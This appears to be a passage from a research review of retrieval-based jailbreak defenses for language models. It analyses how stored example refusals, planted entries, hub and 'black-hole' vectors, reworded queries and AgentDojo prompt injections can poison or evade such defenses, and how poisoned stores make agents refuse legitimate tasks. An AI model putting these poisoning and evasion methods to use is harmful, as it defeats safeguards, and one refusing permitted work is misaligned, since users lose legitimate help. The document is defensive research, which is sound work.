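| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.5% | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7% | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.6% | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5% | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 90.8% | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4% | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen a role prompt and weaken a task prompt. The largest gain for a role prompt is 4.5 points in their abstract but 4.3 in their introduction. Both figures are in the table, 4.5 for Qwen-7B-Chat with refusals and 4.3 for Pangu with ordinary exchanges.

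For ordinary exchanges, the researchers report a mean gain of 2.0 points with the role prompt and a mean loss of 6.6 points with the task prompt. The loss covers all five rows, but the gain leaves out the reasoning mode. The other four rows average a gain of 1.4 points, not 2.0, and all five average a gain of 0.1. Across the study's four test collections, all four combinations of prompt and examples averaged a loss, of 0.6 and 0.9 points with the role prompt and 3.0 and 4.0 points with the task prompt. The spread between models was larger than any of these averages.

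The evidence that examples harm task prompts is stronger than the evidence that they help role prompts. In the worst case, three ordinary, harmless questions and answers reduced Qwen-7B-Chat's share of safe answers from 96.5% to 75.3%. Three example refusals also made the model less safe, which is the opposite of what the simple Bayesian calculation predicts.

The researchers suggest that examples draw attention away from a task instruction but reinforce a role. They did not measure attention inside the models, and added text should draw attention away from a role prompt too. They also tried only one wording of each prompt, so some other difference between the two prompts could explain the result. Whatever the cause, a set of refusals that helps under one system prompt may do damage under another, so a change to the system prompt is a reason to test the example store again.

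Reasoning modes, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, did worse throughout this study. Under jailbreaks and with no defense, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 75.6% of the time in its normal mode and 52.0% in its reasoning mode. For Pangu the figures were 84.3% and 42.1%. The role prompt alone raised Qwen's reasoning mode to 90.8%, but adding any of the sets of examples lowered it again. This is a reason to test refusals before adding them to a reasoning model. However, these models are small and the tests with examples covered only one reasoning mode, so larger reasoning models may react differently.

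### Good and bad examples in one prompt

Top-k retrieval can place a planted entry next to several sound ones. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, studied a related mixture. In each of their examples, an assistant answers a request, which is harmless in some examples and harmful in others. They put up to 128 examples in a prompt, followed by one of 1,404 harmful requests, and tested each request with two random draws of examples.

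If models learned only that "the assistant complies", harmful and harmless examples would raise harmful compliance equally. The researchers rejected that hypothesis for all four models. They then held the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones, and the results varied by model.

| Model | Compliance with no examples | Effect of adding harmless examples | Gap between harmful examples last and first |
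|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | Lower harmful compliance | About 19 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | Lower harmful compliance | 35 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | No significant effect | About 13 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | Slightly higher harmful compliance | At most 2 points |

Dai and Patel summarize the effect with a logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a model complies with a harmful request. In the fitted regression, increasing the number of harmless examples from 0 to 31 cuts Gemma's odds by about half and raises GPT-OSS's odds by about 12%, from a low base.

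The oddest result came from Llama, which complied with harmful requests 10.5 points less often after seeing 48 harmless examples followed by 16 harmful ones than with no examples at all. An account with only two behaviors, safe and unsafe, cannot explain this, because every example in the prompt shows compliance. Adding a third behavior, an ordinary assistant that helps with harmless requests and refuses harmful ones, can explain the result, because the harmless examples are then evidence for that assistant. Dai and Patel offer a similar explanation, but they did not examine the models' internals to confirm it.

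The models' answers depended on whether the request in an example was really harmful, not simply on the example's topic or style. The pattern held with general conversation, harmless questions close to sensitive subjects, and harmless rewrites that kept the sentence structure of the harmful requests. If this carries over to defensive stores, an attacker who plants a permissive entry needs to include an actual harmful exchange, which a filter could look for.

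OLMo's developers have released versions from successive stages of its training, and comparing them showed that training changed the effect of harmless examples. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, harmless examples made OLMo more willing to comply with harmful requests. After preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the examples no longer did this. A store that works with one version of a model may therefore have a different effect after an update, even if its entries are unchanged.

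Order had a large effect on three of the four models. The last column of the table shows results for prompts with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, right before the new request. It was about as low when they came in the middle as when they came first, so nearness to the request seems to be what matters. In a prompt with 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time when the harmful ones came last and between 22% and 32% in other orders. With no examples, it complied 22.4% of the time.

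In a retrieval system, the software that assembles the prompt decides the order of the examples. If it places the most similar entry last, an attacker whose planted entry ranks first for similarity also gets the most influential position. Reversing the order would weaken the planted entry, but it would also weaken the best legitimate entry when there is no attack.

Adding a cheerful phrase of agreement to the start of every example answer raised compliance by 9 to 16 points on Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points on Gemma. The researchers suspect that the phrase either alerted Gemma or disrupted the way it normally answers.

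GPT-OSS-20B barely reacted to any of this although it is a reasoning model, which is a counterexample to the idea that reasoning alone makes a model easy to sway with examples. However, the two studies used different attacks, and Dai and Patel suggest that GPT-OSS may have been trained to resist long lists of harmful examples. Their examples also contained no refusals, so the tests are more informative about permissive entries than about the entries a defender would ordinarily store.

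### What refusals do to legitimate requests

A defensive store mostly holds refusals, which can teach a model to refuse too much. *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* (Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, 2026) measured this effect in models that answer questions about medical images. A harmful question might ask how to use a scan for insurance fraud, and a legitimate one what a scan suggests about the lungs.

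The researchers had language models write the examples and then picked some at random for each question, so the results reflect the examples and not the quality of a search. The table shows results for Llava-Med-v1, and its last column is calculated with the F1 formula given earlier.

| Refusal examples | ASR on harmful questions | FRR on legitimate questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6% | 2.1% | 43% |
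| 2 | 17.9% | 30.6% | 75% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 22.8% | 82% |
| 8 | 21.3% | 12.8% | 83% |
| 16 | 32.6% | 6.3% | 78% |

Two example refusals in the prompt stopped most harmful answers, but the model then refused almost a third of legitimate questions. With more example refusals, it refused fewer legitimate questions, but beyond four it also answered more harmful ones. Simple Bayesian updating does not predict that sixteen example refusals would protect less than four. Perhaps the model picks up a crude habit of refusing from a short list and loses it in a long one, but the study does not test this.

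The newer Llava-Med-v1.5 gained less protection from four refusal examples, which lowered its ASR from 61.5% to 42.6%, but its FRR rose only from 3.0% to 4.6%. The two versions use different underlying language models, so the effect of refusal examples on FRR depends heavily on the model. Both models are small by current standards, and the researchers identified refusals by keywords, which can misclassify an evasive or partial answer.

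Xue and colleagues also tried examples in which the assistant answers a legitimate medical question. Sixteen of these lowered Llava-Med-v1's ASR from 72.6% to 60.8% without raising its FRR. Examples of ordinary help also made harmful compliance less likely in Llama and Gemma. The protection was weak compared with that from refusal examples.

Combining the two kinds of examples gave intermediate results, and the order mattered again. When the refusals came last, the model resisted harmful questions best but also refused legitimate questions most often. When the refusals came first, it refused few legitimate questions but was almost as unsafe as with no examples. A random order gave results in between, and the researchers chose it as their default.

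Based on these findings, an operator can limit false refusals without removing entries by retrieving some examples of legitimate help along with the refusals. The findings also suggest that an attacker could make a medical system turn away patients' questions by planting a reasonable refusal, even if the entry is neither false nor strange, as long as it reaches the prompt alongside the wrong questions. An outdated refusal could have the same effect with no attacker involved.

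### Altered examples

In the experiments so far, the examples openly display the behavior they encourage, so a person reading them could tell a refusal from a harmful answer. An attacker can also alter an example so that it still looks correct but misleads the model. The main experiments on such altered examples date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly concern classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

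One attack, advICL, makes small changes to the words or characters of the examples but leaves their labels and the new input unchanged. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, required each altered example to stay close to the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between their embeddings. They counted an attack as successful when a correct answer became wrong, so their success rate doesn't measure how often a model gives harmful answers.

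On a task of sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, altering a single example flipped 59.4% of LLaMA-7B's correct answers. When the prompt had eight examples and the attacker could alter any of them, 97.7% of correct answers flipped, and accuracy fell from 77.8% to 1.8%. More examples usually help a model, but here they gave the attacker more text to alter. A variant of the attack that did not require knowing the new input in advance still succeeded 72.3% of the time on the same task. This variant more closely resembles the situation of someone who plants an entry and waits for other people's requests.

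Some of the other results are less impressive than they look. On a task of judging whether or not one sentence follows from another, the attack flipped every correct answer from LLaMA-7B with eight examples. But the model's accuracy was only 61.8% before the attack, not far above guessing, so its correct answers were probably easy to flip. The attacker also needed to see the model's score for each possible label, which a public chatbot may not reveal.

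ICLAttack plants a trigger, either a phrase or a format, in correctly labelled examples that all share one label. The model learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears in a new input. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, report an average success rate of 95.0% over three datasets on OPT, an early family of open models. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger barely changed. On film reviews, for instance, one form of the attack succeeded every time against OPT-13B, while accuracy without the trigger fell by less than two points.

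The correct labels make this attack worrying for a defensive store, because a reviewer who checks whether each stored response suits its request would find nothing wrong. Everyday performance would not drop enough to reveal the attack either. Zhao and colleagues, however, assume an attacker who controls the whole deployment, including the choice of examples. Someone who can only submit attacks to a store has much less control, since the search may not retrieve the planted entries together. But that person could send the trigger themselves, without waiting for an innocent user to type it.

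ICLPoison, also from 2024, alters example text to shift the model's internal activations. In the same year, Yu and colleagues studied retrieved examples and found that retrieval made models harder to fool when the attacker altered the query, but easier to fool when the attacker altered the examples. Their remedy, DARD, adds attacked examples to the pool being searched. A store of past attacks already works in a similar way.

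The success rates for advICL and ICLAttack come from models released in 2023 or earlier, several of which had no safety training, so they do not predict how often a current model would fail. They also measure wrong labels, which are easier to cause than a full answer that the model's training discourages. The results do show that an example can look sound to a careful reader and still mislead the model.

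## Geometry and retrieval tests: how similarity search can be gamed

An entry can change an answer only if the search retrieves it and puts it in the prompt. The prompt experiments skipped retrieval. In a working store, an embedding model determines which entries are retrieved, and closeness in its embedding space does not measure which past attack matters for a safety decision.

### Why near does not mean relevant

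An embedding combines the topic, format, language and tone of a text into one list of numbers. Two requests can have a high cosine similarity because they ask for the same harmful thing or because they use the same trick to get it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

In a simplified model, each embedding is the sum of two vectors, one for the jailbreak wrapper and one for the topic, and the vectors for different wrappers and topics are at right angles to each other. The store holds a request for explosives instructions presented as a role-play. The table gives that request's cosine similarity to three new requests.

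| New request | Wrapper arrow twice as long | Topic arrow twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| A children's story in the same role-play | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The explosives request with no wrapper | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| The explosives request in a cipher | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If wrappers dominate, the best match is the harmless story and the worst is the explosives request in a cipher. If topics dominate, the search finds both explosives requests but would miss a fraud request in the same role-play, which would also score 0.20. Real embeddings do not separate the two this cleanly, and an operator who downloads an embedding model has little control over which dominates. Attackers can exploit the mismatch by adding entries to the store or by changing their requests.

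### Crowding

In the toy store, A lies at 0 degrees, B at 40 and C at 90, and a query at 10 degrees retrieves A and B. Suppose an attacker adds entries at 8 and 12 degrees. Each is 2 degrees from the query and scores 0.999, above A's 0.985, so the query now retrieves the two new entries instead of A and B. A itself is unchanged, so a reviewer who inspected it would find nothing wrong.

The number of planted entries an attacker needs depends on k, the number of entries retrieved, and hardly at all on the size of the store. Safety Context Retrieval (SCR) puts four entries in the prompt, so four planted entries in a store of 50,000 (0.008%) can take all four places for requests on a narrow topic. They would rarely be retrieved for other requests, so the attacker has to know roughly what the request will say. Someone planning to send a jailbreak knows the exact wording because they will write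 it, but someone who wants the system to refuse other people's medical questions has to guess how those will be worded.

Researchers first studied crowding in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using documents found by a search. PoisonedRAG, an attack from 2024, puts the target question into the planted documents so that they match it closely. AgentPoison, also from 2024, pairs planted records with a trigger, so that a request containing the trigger is likely to retrieve them.

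How often such attacks succeed depends on the rest of the system. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) later retested PoisonedRAG on a collection of factual questions with GPT-4o. When the system used only a similarity search, the model gave the attacker's answer to 88.2% of the target questions. With chunking and reranking added, two steps common in commercial systems, the rate fell to 13.3%. Chunking splits documents into short passages before embedding them, and reranking uses a second model to read each candidate passage together with the question and reorder the candidates.

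Chunking split up the planted documents, and at the smallest chunk size, the best piece of a PoisonedRAG document typically kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. But an attack that Nie and colleagues built for the full system, including chunking, succeeded 92.2% of the time, and four defenses designed for poisoned documents lowered that only to between 69% and 84%. In their main test, the attacker had open models of the same type as the target's reranker.

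The drop to 13.3% may not carry over to an example store. The test combined chunking with reranking, and a store of short examples has no long documents to chunk. The outcome also differs, because the attack produced false answers to factual questions rather than harmful answers.

#### Filtering near-copies

One countermeasure is to reject entries that resemble each other too closely. Filters that compare words are easy to evade by rewording. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) uses groups of six passages that support the same false answer in different words, enough to fill most of the top ten search results. Two passages in the same group share 32% of their words on average. A filter with a 60% overlap threshold caught every group of near-copies but none of the reworded groups. With filters that compare embeddings, a threshold strict enough to catch more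 planted passages also removed more sound ones.

Membrane's duplicate check compares embeddings, and it can prevent later cells from outranking a sound one. Suppose the best sound cell is 10 degrees from the request and all cells have the same weight. Any cell that outranks it must also lie within 10 degrees of the request, and so within 20 degrees of the sound cell. Membrane rejects new cells within about 32 degrees of an existing one, so it would reject any later cell close enough to outrank the sound one.

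The guarantee holds only for sound cells within 16 degrees of the request, which means a cosine similarity of at least about 0.96. If B were the best sound entry and 30 degrees from the request, an attacker could place an entry 40 degrees from B and only 10 from the request. Membrane's cells describe attacks in general terms, so a real request will probably seldom match one as closely as 0.96. The check also has the drawback, described earlier, that it rejects sound cells that resemble older ones.

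#### Caps on families of entries

Self-Evolving Defense (SED) selects three rules, with at most two from any one family. This cap works against planted rules if they are all in a different family from the sound rule, because the third place then remains open.

The cap on entries per family can backfire if the planted entries are in the same family as the rule they displace, as similar rules tend to be. Suppose the search selects three entries from the toy store, and the planted ones at 8 and 12 degrees belong to A's family. They fill the family's two places, so the search skips A and takes B. Without the cap, A would have come third and reached the prompt. SED also adds the family's parent rule, which may cover the same attack, and its organizer may merge planted near-copies before they can displace A.

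Even when no one has poisoned the store, the cap can exclude a third useful rule about the attack at hand. In tests by Le and colleagues, organizing rules into families lowered the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that learns from its failures, from 28.1% to 17.8%. The tests combined the cap with merging and parent rules, so they do not show how much the cap contributed.

#### A second relevance check

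Membrane instructs its relevance critic to compare attack strategies and disregard shared names, addresses and dates. The wider search that supplies the critic's candidates matters as much as the critic. In the toy store, a search for three candidates would return A behind the two planted entries, and a critic could then drop those two and keep A. In Membrane, an attacker has to fill 15 places instead of five to keep a sound cell from reaching the critic.

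The check is expensive, as measurements by Choi and colleagues show.

| Test | F1 without critic | F1 with critic | Seconds per request without | Seconds per request with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (chat) | 91.7% | 93.4% | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| AgentHarm (agents) | 78.6% | 82.2% | 2.4 | 14.6 |

Each request took about six times as long. On HarmBench the critic lowered the attack success rate from 12.7% to 9.1% and raised the false refusal rate from 2.6% to 3.5%. In other tests on a later version, the critic added only 1.0 point of F1 on HarmBench and 0.1 on AgentHarm. None of these tests included planted entries, so the gains come from removing ordinary bad matches.

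A relevance check also can't reliably filter out false advice that is on topic, however much computing it uses. A planted entry can describe the right attack but give a false condition for allowing it. The critic can keep the entry because it is relevant, and the guard then has to detect that the advice is wrong.

### Hubs

Crowding works for one narrow topic, while a hub is an entry that ranks among the nearest neighbors of many unrelated requests. Entry B is a small example because it is one of the two nearest entries for every query between 0 and 90 degrees, even when it is 50 degrees away. This effect is much more persistent in high dimensions than in two, where it disappears as a store fills up because each query soon has closer neighbors on both sides.

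Suppose a store has 100 entries, each at right angles to all the others, which is possible in 100 or more dimensions. Any two entries then have a similarity of 0. If a new entry points equally toward all of them, its similarity to each is 1/√100, or 0.1, which is low but higher than the similarity between any two original entries. A request that points exactly at any original entry therefore retrieves that entry first and the new one second.

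Real entries are not all at right angles, but a more general relation holds. If x is a request, c is the average of all the stored arrows, each scaled to length 1, and |c| is the length of that average, then

average similarity of x to the stored entries = |c| × cos(x, c)

Unless all the entries point the same way, |c| is less than 1, so the middle direction matches x better than the average entry does whenever cos(x, c) is positive. To reach the prompt, an entry pointing in that direction must score higher than nearly all the others, not just higher than average. This is likely in high dimensions, where similarities cluster closely around their average and few entries score much higher.

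#### The black-hole attack

In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned this property into an attack. They found that the middle of a real collection is almost empty, so a vector planted there has little competition. In a large collection, a single central point covers too few topics, so the attack plants vectors at the centers of many clusters of similar entries. The attacker does not need to know what users will ask.

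The researchers added planted vectors numbering 1% of each collection's size and tested three embedding models. The table shows the range of results across those models with exact search.

| Collection | Share of top-ten places taken | Queries with at least one planted result |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions | 47–58% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO | 30–55% | 46–72% |

The last column shows what Li and colleagues call attack success, which counts planted results rather than changed answers. They measured the effect on answers separately, with a question-answering system whose score on HotpotQA fell from 51.8 to 37.0. Reranking more candidates helped little, and the attack rate stayed above 80% on all three collections in that test.

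This attacker writes vectors directly into the database and attaches text to them afterward. SCR, Membrane and SED all compute embeddings from text, so someone who can only submit a request or report a jailbreak cannot carry out the attack in this form. An intruder with database access could, and so could someone who publishes a dataset with precomputed embeddings, if an operator loads them without recomputing them. In three public datasets of this kind, planted vectors took 71% to 76% of the places in the top ten results.

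Recomputing every embedding from its text removes the planted vectors. Li and colleagues, whose largest test had 138 million documents, consider that this takes too much compute to do often in production systems. Their objection applies much less to attack stores, which are far smaller. Membrane holds at most 200 cells, and SCR has 50,000 entries. An operator can recompute the embeddings on a schedule and compare them with the stored ones.

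Small stores have more reason to take this precaution. In tests with 100 to 100,000 entries, a single vector at the center was the nearest neighbor more often when the collection was small. A rule store with a few dozen entries is at or below the small end of that range.

#### Which stores are most exposed

The attack can also work without a copy of the store. In another version, Li and colleagues placed vectors using public sets of questions and the same embedding model as the target. These vectors filled more than 30% of the top-ten places in 10 of 14 collections, and 98.3% in one. The attack failed in the four collections where the stored texts were closest to the queries, including Quora, where both are questions.

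A store like SCR's resembles Quora in that respect, because it compares requests with earlier requests. Rule stores may be more exposed to this version, because they compare a request with a rule, which is a different kind of text. This is an inference from document collections, and harmless user questions could still lie far from SCR's stored attacks.

An attacker can sometimes create a hub without direct access to the vectors. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) showed that crafted images and audio clips can match many more queries than natural hubs do. Defenses against natural hubs failed when the attacker aimed crafted hubs at a particular concept. Text is harder to change unnoticeably than an image or a recording, so these results do not show how easily someone could write an entry that acts as a hub.

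#### Finding hubs

Hubs can be detected by how often they appear in search results. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports that a planted hub appears for 20% to 50% of queries or more, compared with 2% to 5% for a normal document. Li and colleagues tested a filter that runs sample searches and removes any entry that appears more than twice as often as the median entry, counting only entries retrieved at least once. On HotpotQA, the filter cut the planted entries' share of top-ten places from 77% to 7%, while the search kept about 96% of its accuracy.

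The same filter barely worked against vectors based on public questions, lowering the share from 93.4% to 91.9%. The sample searches used stored documents as queries, so they seldom retrieved these vectors, which lay near users' questions. An operator with a log of real requests could use those requests as the sample queries instead, which should reduce the mismatch.

Counting how often entries appear has another drawback in a defensive store, where some should appear often. Le and colleagues recorded 289 of the 303 uses of SED's role-play rule on HarmBench as successes. A filter that deletes unusually popular entries might remove the most useful rule in the store. SED's store has only 12 rules, so a person could review the popular ones before deleting any.

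Changing the embeddings to reduce hubs is less attractive. Li and colleagues tried one method that subtracts the average vector and rescales what remains. It cut the planted share of results to between 2% and 12%, but the search then found only 59% to 77% of the results it should have returned. With another method, the search found at least 86% of those results, but planted vectors still filled 65% to 83% of the places in the search results.

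### Moving the query

An attacker who cannot write to the store can still reword the request until the search no longer returns A. In the toy store, this happens once the query passes 45 degrees, where C becomes closer to it than A. At 70 degrees, the search returns C (0.940) and B (0.866), while A scores 0.342.

Moving a request a long way in the similarity search helps the attacker only if the protected model still understands it. It may, because the search uses a separate embedding model that reduces the whole request to one vector, while the protected model can work through the text before answering, for example by translating a foreign phrase or reversing a simple code. In Membrane, the embedding model has about 300 million weights and the guard has 8 billion.

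SCR uses a larger embedding model, with about 7 billion weights, which may narrow the gap. But Chen and colleagues report that the embedding model occupied 29.0 GB of graphics memory, nearly as much as the 30.3 GB for the protected model. With four retrieved examples, the time to process the test questions rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. The search accounted for 13.3 seconds of the increase, and longer prompts accounted for most of the rest.

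#### How well the search finds known attacks

Chen and colleagues tested whether the search could retrieve examples of the same attack as a test request. They filled stores with 500 to 50,000 general harmful requests, added a growing number of entries for one new attack, and checked whether the four entries nearest to a test request came from that attack. With 8 to 16 entries for ReNeLLM or Skeleton Key, accuracy was nearly perfect at every store size. Accuracy was lower for harmful requests translated into another language. The researchers point out that the store already contained some multilingual requests, which the search could return instead.

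These are good results for repeated attacks, but the test requests were not written to evade the search. Requests made with ReNeLLM share a few formats, and those made with Skeleton Key share much of their wording. In the arrow model, the requests in each group share a long wrapper arrow, which an attacker who knows how the search works has a reason to vary.

Retrieving the right attack is also different from stopping it. The table shows the retrieval results alongside the attack success rates, averaged over three protected models. The researchers measured the success rates after adding 100 entries per attack.

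| Attack | Entries from the right attack retrieved | ASR with no defense | ASR with SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Key | Nearly 100% | 53.4% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 9.7% |
| Translation | Lower | 13.3% | 0.0% |

Skeleton Key still succeeded in a fifth of attempts, although the search almost always found examples of it. On Qwen, its success rate fell only from 42.9% to 32.6%. The translation attack never succeeded, even though the search matched it less well, perhaps because refusals of other multilingual requests also worked against it. It was also the weakest of the three attacks before the defense was added. An operator who monitors only retrieval accuracy could therefore overestimate or underestimate the defense.

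#### Indexing by attack strategy

Membrane is designed to give the wrapper more weight than the topic. The model that writes its cells names each one after the attack strategy, so a request for places that trade in illegal ivory and a request for a hateful email both go under persuasion if they rely on the same kind of argument. Changing the topic then doesn't move a request away from the right cell. This corresponds to the column of the arrow model where the wrapper arrow is longer.

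That column also shows a drawback of strategy indexing, since the harmless story in the same role-play scored 0.80. When Choi and colleagues replaced raw exchanges with rules, false refusals rose more on agent tasks than on HarmBench. On agent tasks they rose from 12.7% to 27.3%, while attack success fell from 30.3% to 18.7%. Learning from paired harmless requests brought false refusals back down to 13.2%, so strategy indexing needs a supply of such requests.

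An attacker can still change the strategy. Membrane also embeds the incoming request without first identifying its strategy, so the search compares an actual attack with a description of one. Strange-looking text may be easier to match than text that reads naturally. On HarmBench, FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of letters or words, never got past Membrane, while persuasive rewrites succeeded 22.3% of the time. But the guard may have recognized the scrambled text without help from the store, so this difference is only weak evidence that the search matches strange text more easily.

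Hu and Hooi's system avoids this comparison because a language model labels the request before the search. A capable model can recognize a role-play or a code that an embedding misses. However, this requires another model call for each request, and if an attacker tricks the model into choosing the wrong label, the system retrieves rules for the wrong attack.

#### Requests that match nothing

A minimum similarity can keep irrelevant entries out of the prompt but doesn't recover the right entry when it is missing. At 70 degrees, C and B both pass SED's minimum of 0.70, so the operator sees two apparently good matches and no sign that A is missing. At 140 degrees, the best score is 0.643, so the search returns nothing.

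When the search returns nothing, harmless questions are not matched with unrelated refusals, but the model has only its own training to defend against an unfamiliar attack. Le and colleagues acknowledge that SED may fail to retrieve useful rules for attacks very different from those it has seen. The operator can log requests that match nothing, and it would be sensible to have a person or a separate model review a sample of them for attacks that the store lacks.

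## Poisoning trials on complete defenses

A planted entry does damage only if it enters the store, reaches the prompt and changes a decision. In 2026 two groups each tested all three steps together by poisoning a working defense and counting its errors. Choi and colleagues poisoned their own system, Membrane. Noor and Jiang (2026) poisoned Self-Evolving Defense (SED) in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. Both defenses kept blocking attacks but refused many more legitimate requests.

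### Membrane's poisoning trial

Choi and colleagues filled Membrane's store from 80 harmful requests and 80 harmless counterparts, then added poison at rates of 10% and 20%. One arm of the trial used safe requests presented as unsafe, to cause refusals, and the other used unsafe requests presented as safe, to let jailbreaks through.

Each arm had two attackers. An outsider controlled the feedback that Membrane learned from but could not see inside the system, so the planner, writer and validator processed everything the outsider planted. An intruder knew the exact format of the cells and wrote finished ones directly into the database.

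| Poison | Refusal arm: FRR | Jailbreak arm: ASR | Jailbreak arm: FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Outsider, 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Outsider, 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Intruder, 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Intruder, 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% |

The published rates are all consistent with a test of 240 requests of each kind. If that was the sample size, the outsider's jailbreak poison raised the number of successful attacks from five to six. The outsider's refusal poison raised false refusals from 26 to 37, which could partly be chance, but the intruder's raised them to 77. Poison meant to let jailbreaks through also increased false refusals. At a 20% poisoning rate, the outsider's version raised the false refusal rate from 5.0% to 9.2%.

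Few planted cells reached the guard. At the 20% poisoning rate, the search returned them 5.6% to 9.2% of the time, depending on the attacker and the arm, and the relevance critic then removed 36% to 44% of those. If planted cells made up a fifth of the store, a random search would have returned them about 20% of the time, so similarity matching cut their retrieval by more than half.

At one point, Choi and colleagues describe the retrieval rate as the share of requests whose retrieved set contained poison. But poison in 9.2% of requests could not by itself raise refusals by 21.3 points. The figures are more consistent if 9.2% is the share of retrieved cells that were planted. With five cells per request, that would average 0.46 planted cells per request, or 0.26 after the critic removes 43.6% of them.

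By the same arithmetic, the outsider got about 0.24 planted cells per request past the critic, almost as many as the intruder, yet FRR rose by only 4.6 points. The intruder's larger effect therefore seems to have come from more persuasive cells rather than a greater number of them. Membrane's writer redrafts everything that arrives through the learning process, which may have weakened the outsider's poison more than the search did.

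The guard reads the request, a list of policy categories and the retrieved cells, so a planted cell that reaches it does not determine the decision by itself. Choi and colleagues attribute the steady ASR to the cells' role as non-binding context. The trial also put fairly little pressure on the search, since the researchers describe crafted text but no attempt to place cells close to particular requests, as a crowding attack would.

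### Weighting entries by provenance

Choi and colleagues counter the intruder by giving cells of unknown origin a low weight, w, set at 0.1 in the trial. An unvetted cell that matches the request perfectly scores only w, while a vetted cell scores (1 + cos θ)/2. The vetted cell therefore scores higher whenever its cosine is above 2w − 1. The table shows how the choice of weight affects the outcome.

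| Weight of unvetted cells | Best possible score | Vetted cells that a perfect match can beat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Cosine below −0.8 (more than 143° from the request) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Cosine below 0 (more than 90°) |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Cosine below 0.4 (more than 66°) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Cosine below 0.8 (more than 37°) |

The embeddings of real texts almost never point in nearly opposite directions, so a weight of 0.1 effectively excludes a cell from the search results. In the trial, the search stopped returning the intruder's cells. At the 20% poisoning rate, FRR in the refusal arm fell from 32.1% to 10.8%, the same as with no poison.

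The switch works only if there are enough vetted cells to fill the search results. Membrane's search collects 15 candidates, so in a new store with ten vetted cells, five unvetted ones would still reach the critic. The switch also requires that an intruder can't change the weight. Someone who can write a cell could perhaps write its weight too, unless the operator keeps the vetting record elsewhere.

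One way to protect that record is to sign each entry cryptographically. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves only that an authorized component wrote the entry, not that the entry is true. An attacker who takes over a plugin with write permission can produce false entries with valid signatures.

Membrane has a similar weakness. Cells from its own learning process get full weight, so the remedy does not protect against an outsider. When the planner updates an existing cell, the new text keeps the old weight, so a false lesson can get the weight of a cell that someone vetted earlier.

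An operator could close this gap by giving learned cells a weight of 0.1 as well, but that would keep every genuine lesson from taking effect until someone reviewed it. The delay could do serious harm during a new attack. When Choi and colleagues tested a persuasion attack that was not in the store, live learning cut ASR from 46.6% to 27.0%. With all new cells at 0.1, the rate would probably stay near 46.6% until the review. A weight between 0.1 and 1 does not solve the problem, because a genuine cell and a false one get the same score if they match the request equally well.

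*SAFE-Mem* (2026) applies a related idea to the memory of ordinary agents. It keeps planted text as a record of what a source claimed, but the agent may act only on claims with enough authority. On GPT-5.6-terra, planted text entered memory in 38.0% of attacks but reached the prompt in only 1.1%, compared with 30.2% without the defense. A user's genuine request to remember something raised the authority of the user's claim in 90% to 94% of cases and never raised that of the attacker's text.

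An attack store has no equally trusted user, because its entries come from the people it is supposed to guard against. The operator must therefore decide which entries to promote, but may not be able to judge them one at a time. *MemPoison* (2026) describes attacks split into pieces that each look plausible and do harm only when the search returns them together. A filter that checks each piece as it arrives must either admit it or also block harmless text that looks the same.

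### Teaching SED too broad a rule

Noor and Jiang's attacker never touches SED's store. Instead, the attacker gives the defense a real attack to learn from.

The main experiment uses a simulated Slack workspace from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent will read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent obeys. SED's judge correctly labels the run harmful, but its synthesizer often writes a rule that all membership changes are unsafe, instead of the correct rule, which is to ignore those that come from untrusted content. The agent then refuses when an authorized user asks it to add a colleague.

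SED's released code for AgentDojo uses the benchmark's own security checker to decide which runs to learn from. A deployed system would have no such checker, so Noor and Jiang used SED's judge instead. The protected agent ran on a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash served as judge and synthesizer.

The researchers compared a poisoned store with a clean one that had learned from a different, ordinary injection. They built each store ten times, froze it, and gave the agent five legitimate membership and invitation tasks. With the clean store, the agent completed 50 of 50. After one poisoned run, it completed 18 of 50, refusing at least one task in each of the ten repetitions. It still completed every unrelated task.

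The poisoned store still stopped the original attack in all 60 attempts, whereas the attack succeeded in all six attempts without a store. An operator who monitored only attack success would therefore have seen no sign of the poisoning.

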